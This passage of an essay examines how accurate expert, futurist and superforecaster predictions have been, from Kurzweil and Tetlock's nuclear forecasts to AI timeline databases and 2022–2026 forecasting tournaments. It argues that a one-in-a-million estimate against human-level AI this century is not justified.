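Kurzweil's predictions are a useful case because so many people have graded them. In 1999 he published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later graded the 2009 predictions and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the same predictions, and their verdicts were about evenly divided between right and wrong. When Armstrong did the same for the 2019 predictions, volunteers marked more than half of them as plainly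 false.

The graders didn't all use the same list of statements, so 7% and 86% aren't strictly comparable. But the range is so wide that a reader learns very little from hearing only that a futurist was "mostly right". Many of the predictions described a technology as common or routine, and a generous grader could mark one correct if a few enthusiasts owned the product.

### Bombs and borders

None of those forecasters attached a probability to each claim, so their records can't show whether they were overconfident. Tetlock and colleagues collected probabilities, but for political events rather than technologies. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered a similar set of questions, plus 40 about whether borders would change or regions would secede.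 The last forecast periods ended in 2022.

Someone counted as an expert on a topic if they had worked on it professionally. The others were well-educated generalists. All of them worked fast, at about a minute per country. The study also scored two simple strategies, one that always predicted no change and one that always gave the actual base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

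| Topic and horizon | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

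Experts were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons at every horizon. In 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average chance of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured how well the forecasters told events from non-events. Their measure is the chance that forecasters gave a randomly chosen event a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nuclear experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25 years, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. So accuracy doesn't have to collapse within a few years, at least on topics that change slowly.

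In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests that nuclear programs are so technical that people who only follow the news misread their progress, whereas an informed reader can understand a border dispute about as well as a specialist. The political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation is that expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that aren't obvious to everyone. Building a bomb takes well-defined steps, while countries break up in many ways.

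The experts' lead rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the first two held their tests within weeks of each other. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance on average, slightly more than the generalists did, but Iran had not tested a weapon by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues found that the experts would have kept their lead if Iran had tested one, but warn that a nuclear war before 2022 would have hurt the experts' scores more than the generalists', because the experts had thought war less likely.

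The study's probability scale was too coarse to test very small chances. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, and were told to answer zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 0.1. Zero therefore covered every chance below about 5%, whether the forecaster meant 4% or one in a million, and 65% of all the answers were zero.

The published tables don't show how often those "zero" events happened, but the calibration term of the Brier score sets an upper limit. This term averages the squared gap between each stated probability and how often such events occurred. Over all the answers, it is less than 0.003. If a share *q* of the events rated at zero happened, they alone would add 0.65*q*² to the term, so *q* can't have been higher than about 7%. It may have been far lower, but the answers don't show whether anyone can recognize a chance of one in 10,000.

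### Claims that something will not happen

The 2015 commenter made a negative claim, but most of the forecasts in these studies are positive. People who distrust negative claims tend to rely on famous stories instead. Three of the most popular stories are roughly true but incomplete.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a September 1933 speech that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor. Rutherford was right about the experiments he was discussing, which fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. The reactor used a chain reaction of neutrons, an idea Leo Szilard had after reading a newspaper report of the speech. Rutherford also gave no date or probability.

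In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, so a dated forecast from one of the best-informed people alive was wrong by 48 years. But it was a private remark after a disappointing season with gliders, and Wright was recalling it seven years later. A biography that Orville authorized gives the figure as a thousand years instead of fifty.

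The clearest case is the astronomer Jérôme Lalande, who wrote to the *Journal de Paris* in 1782 that it was impossible in every sense for a man to rise into the air or even stay there, because the wings would have to be enormous. Eighteen months later two men flew over Paris in a hot-air balloon. Lalande's objection to flapping wings was sensible, but he ruled out every possible way of flying, including one he hadn't considered. Scott Alexander similarly objected that the commenter had ruled out every route to human-level AI at once.

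Stories like these lie behind Arthur C. Clarke's claim that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. This is half of his First Law. The other half is that such a scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right. The law seems plausible partly because of how people score these claims. A claim that something is possible has no deadline, so it can be confirmed at any time but is very hard to refute, while a claim that something is impossible can be refuted at any time but never confirmed by waiting.

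Lists of failed predictions also leave out the successes. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences, to which Lalande belonged, announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. That dismissal has held up for 250 years, but people rarely cite it as an example of good expert judgment. A list of three failures can't establish an error rate without the total number of comparable claims. The rate would be 5% if there were 60 such claims and 0.005% if there were 60,000.

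But even a biased list is evidence against an error rate of one in a million. At that rate, scientists would need to have made at least 800,000 such claims for there to be a 5% chance of three failures. If we exclude Rutherford, who was right about the methods he had in mind, and Wright, who was expressing frustration to his brother, Lalande's single failure would still require about 51,000 claims for the same chance. It is doubtful that experts have ever dismissed that many technologies with comparable confidence.

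The systematic studies avoid this kind of selection, because the researchers picked their forecasts without looking for embarrassing ones, but they contain few negative claims. Parente and Anderson-Parente had nine, and Kott and Perconti's account gives only the total of five errors, not how many were among those nine. Even if all nine were right, the sample would be too small to rule out an error rate of 28%.

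Kott and Perconti's list includes four statements with the word "not", all from the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He predicted that laser weapons, electromagnetic guns and battery-driven battlefield vehicles would not be available by 2020, and that networks would not have the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield. The paper gives no scores for individual statements, but the forecast about networks looks wrong, since troops were watching live video from drones well before 2020. The generous definition that makes positive forecasts more likely to count as correct also makes negative ones more likely to count as wrong. If one experimental laser on a truck anywhere in the world makes "laser weapons will be available" true, it also makes O'Hanlon's denial false.

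Another way to get negative claims is to imagine a skeptic who denied every positive forecast. If partial credit counts as a share of an error, this skeptic would have been wrong about 76% of the time on Kott and Perconti's list, or about 75% if O'Hanlon's four denials are left out and all four were right. On Kahn and Wiener's list, the skeptic would have been wrong about 45% of the time overall and about 80% in computing. These rates overstate how often skeptics in general are wrong, because forecasters write down what they think is likely, and a sensible skeptic wouldn't deny all of it. But many well-informed people also expect human-level AI, so it resembles the items on those lists more than it resembles a perpetual motion machine.

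Tetlock and colleagues' "no change" strategy provides the largest set of negative claims in these studies. Over 25 years it was wrong on 5 of 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of 40 border questions (23%). Forecasters who used their judgment did better. When experts put the chance of a nuclear declaration below 50%, at any horizon, it happened 2% of the time. When generalists did, it happened 4% of the time. On border questions, the figures were 9% for experts and 10% for generalists.

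The choice of questions partly determined those failure rates. Tetlock and colleagues wanted topics on which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years, and they asked only about plausible candidates. If they had asked about all of the roughly 190 countries, including unlikely candidates such as Iceland and Fiji, a forecast of "no change" would have been wrong less than 2% of the time, because only three countries became nuclear powers.

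## What the record of AI forecasts shows

In 1958 Herbert Simon, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took almost 40 years for a computer to beat the world champion. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. By 1985 no machine came close to doing that.

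These are among the few long-range AI forecasts that anyone can score today. Most of the others have dates in the future or no date.

### Fifteen dates that passed

*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Armstrong and Sotala, used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from publications going back to 1950. Only 95 of them gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if a prediction gave a range, the year itself if it gave a year with a 50% chance, and the median expert's answer if it came from a survey. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

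The resulting dates were often 50 years apart, and seven were later than 2100. (One prediction, of AI in 2207, was Armstrong's own from 2007. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong writes that he no longer stands by it.)

By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed, and all 15 were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala could score only these predictions, the ones with the earliest dates, so the error rate for the whole collection could be lower than 100%.

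A skeptic who had denied all 15 predictions would have been right every time. If the denials were independent, the lowest error rate they could support would be 18%. But all of them were correct because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so together they count for little more than one correct claim.

Many computer scientists of Simon's time were skeptics. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed about ten times as many people as have pre-1980 predictions in the database. Their answers suggest that most didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, a correct forecast over about 40 years. Armstrong's coding rule counts the whole survey as one prediction.

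People who announce a date in public seem to be more optimistic than their colleagues. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the database, has 65 predictions and excludes duplicates, surveys and repeat predictions by the same person. People who volunteered a prediction gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered a survey. The median prediction in the whole set put AI 30 years away, but all six predictions from before 1980 put it closer than that, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. So the failed predictions of the 1960s are good evidence about people who made bold public statements, but weaker evidence about what the whole field believed.

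### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made very similar predictions, and concluded that expertise added nothing. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%).

Four years later, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that this result came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used recorded how each prediction was made, not who made it, so AI researchers counted as experts when they relied on intuition but not when they gave a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil was counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

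Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions put AI 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, and most of their dates haven't arrived, so the differences don't show which group is more accurate.

In a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh used case studies instead of counts and found that experts were generally overconfident. They called for more uncertainty in every type of AI prediction. That counts against both naming a year for AI and being 99.9999% sure that it won't come.

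### The 2022 tournament

The old predictions rarely included probabilities, so they can't be used to test calibration. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect probabilities from 169 people on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly in one of those subjects. The tournament ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

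By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes its 2025 report on them. Three questions asked how well AI systems would score on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The forecasters had given these outcomes the following chances:

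| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who had the better forecasting records, underestimated it more.

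The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. So the participants can't have simply assumed that new technology always disappoints, or that it always arrives sooner than people expect.

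Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That is a point in the skeptic's favor, since "nothing dramatic will happen by 2025" was usually right, although the four AI questions were a clear exception.

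### Four surprises or one

Four unlikely outcomes look like very strong evidence against the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities the superforecasters assigned would give about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, compared with about one in 500 for the experts.

The four outcomes weren't independent, because faster progress in language models made all of them more likely. If they had always happened together or not at all, the probability of all four could have been as high as the smallest probability in each column, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 2.3% event happen, but should hardly ever see a one-in-32,000 event. Nobody can say how badly the forecasters did without knowing how strongly they thought the outcomes were linked. With a correlation of 0.8, the four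 claims would count as about 1.2 independent ones.

An account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, helps explain the shared mistake. Scott Alexander quoted it in 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. According to McCluskey, many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They also remembered other technologies, such as the internet, that had affected economic growth less than predicted. So the failures of Simon's generation may have contributed to the errors of 2022 by giving forecasters a reference class in which AI always falls short.

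A few signs of this were visible within a year. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Alexander cited a leak suggesting that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million to train. The superforecasters had also expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test around 2060, and the experts had said 2045. In this test, a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. Alexander thought GPT-4 was already very close to passing.

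The experts' better forecasts on AI don't necessarily show that technical knowledge helps. McCluskey noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with. One commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites the report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement had been paying attention to AI for years. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

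### From 2025 to 2100

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The correlations between participants' accuracy by 2025 and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so short-range accuracy gave little reason to prefer either estimate.

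Waiting until 2100 may not settle the matter either because, as Alexander pointed out, survival would be weak evidence for one number over the other. Survival is 99.6% likely under the superforecasters' figure and 97% likely under the experts', so it would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a one-in-a-million chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of 2030. In the first round, the superforecasters' answers ranged from zero, perhaps because of rounding, to 21.9%.

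The 38 questions are far too few to support a one-in-a-million estimate. Even if all of them had been independent, near-certain claims and had proved correct, they would support an error rate no lower than 7.6%. Under the same assumptions, all 172 questions would support a rate no lower than 1.7%. The organizers plan to compare accuracy in 2030 and 2050 with the early results. The forecasts for 2050 have a horizon of 28 years, about a third of the horizon of the 2015 commenter's claim.

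### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasters have known about ChatGPT and its successors, and some have done much better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, wrote the analysis with the AI Futures Project and one other group. The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. About half of the survey questions concerned skills that matter for automating AI research.

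| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
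| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. They forecast barely half of the companies' actual revenue, partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

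Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for a higher cybersecurity rating and 65% for acting autonomously, but only 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

These forecasters weren't typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this were no more accurate about 2025 than the others, and if anything slightly less so. As in the tournament, short-range accuracy didn't show who was right about the longer term. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the five tests are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. Five good forecasts of these scores may therefore be little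 better evidence than one.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

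The median expert's forecast was too low, but by less than the percentages suggest. Progress expected to take five years apparently took a few weeks. However, the test had only 15 problems, so the forecast of 14% meant about two solutions, and GPT-5.2 found five. One reader pointed out that earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before.

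A second miss came in spring 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks, in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase the experts had expected over eight months had already happened, though their forecast may still prove close if progress slows.

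These misses are all underestimates, but the institute chose them as highlights, so they aren't a random sample of the panel's forecasts. They also depend on the same language models as the tournament's four surprises, and none of them is a long-range forecast.

*Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, October 2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covers about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as predicted, though there were consistent errors in some highly consequential areas. The total happens to match Alexander's million claims, but these forecasts were made at all levels of probability, with horizons from a few hours to a few years, so they aren't a million near-certain claims about the distant future.

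### Dates that move

Expected dates for human-level AI have changed a great deal in recent years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all five moved their estimates earlier. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047.

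A 13-year change between two surveys a year apart suggests that neither date was very firm. If respondents had expected to learn something that would move their estimate to 2047, they should have moved it already. They may have been surprised by evidence, as they were by the test scores, in which case it was reasonable to change their minds. But their change of opinion doesn't show whether either date is right. The new date could turn out to be much too early, like Simon's, and 80,000 Hours doesn't consider any of the five groups especially reliable.

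The expert panel's views have moved slightly in the same direction. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. Over nine months, the average expert answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster answer from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their original forecast.

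### One in a million against 80%

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which panelists also estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, which is 800,000 times the probability the 2015 commenter gave for human-level AI this century.

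The panel counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available, outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The commenter's "human-level AI" could easily mean something less demanding, which would widen the gap. If most panelists do come to agree, the median expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance of agreement gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

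The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were skeptical about AI in the short term but not in the long term. They gave a median chance of about 75% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI existed. For 2030, they gave 1%, while the AI experts gave 9%, though only five of those experts answered.

All of these figures are opinions. Nobody has scored a forecast about AI in 2100, and the panel's question is only indirectly about AI, since it asks what most panelists will agree on. That distinction is easy to miss. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Critics, most prominently in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say this scenario best matched reality, not how likely it was. The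 institute has since corrected its report.

The commenter can disagree with the panel, but a figure of one in a million requires dismissing it almost completely. If the commenter thinks human-level AI is impossible this century unless the panel's 80% estimate is right, they can give the panel at most one chance in 800,000 of being right to keep the total at one in a million.

The commenter could point out that AI experts have been wrong about dates before. After 15 failures out of 15, Laplace's rule of succession still gives the next prediction a one-in-17 chance of coming true. If the commenter gave the panel's forecast only that chance of being right, their estimate for human-level AI this century would be about 5%. That discount is probably too harsh, because the 15 failures all came from the same unbroken run of years without human-level AI.
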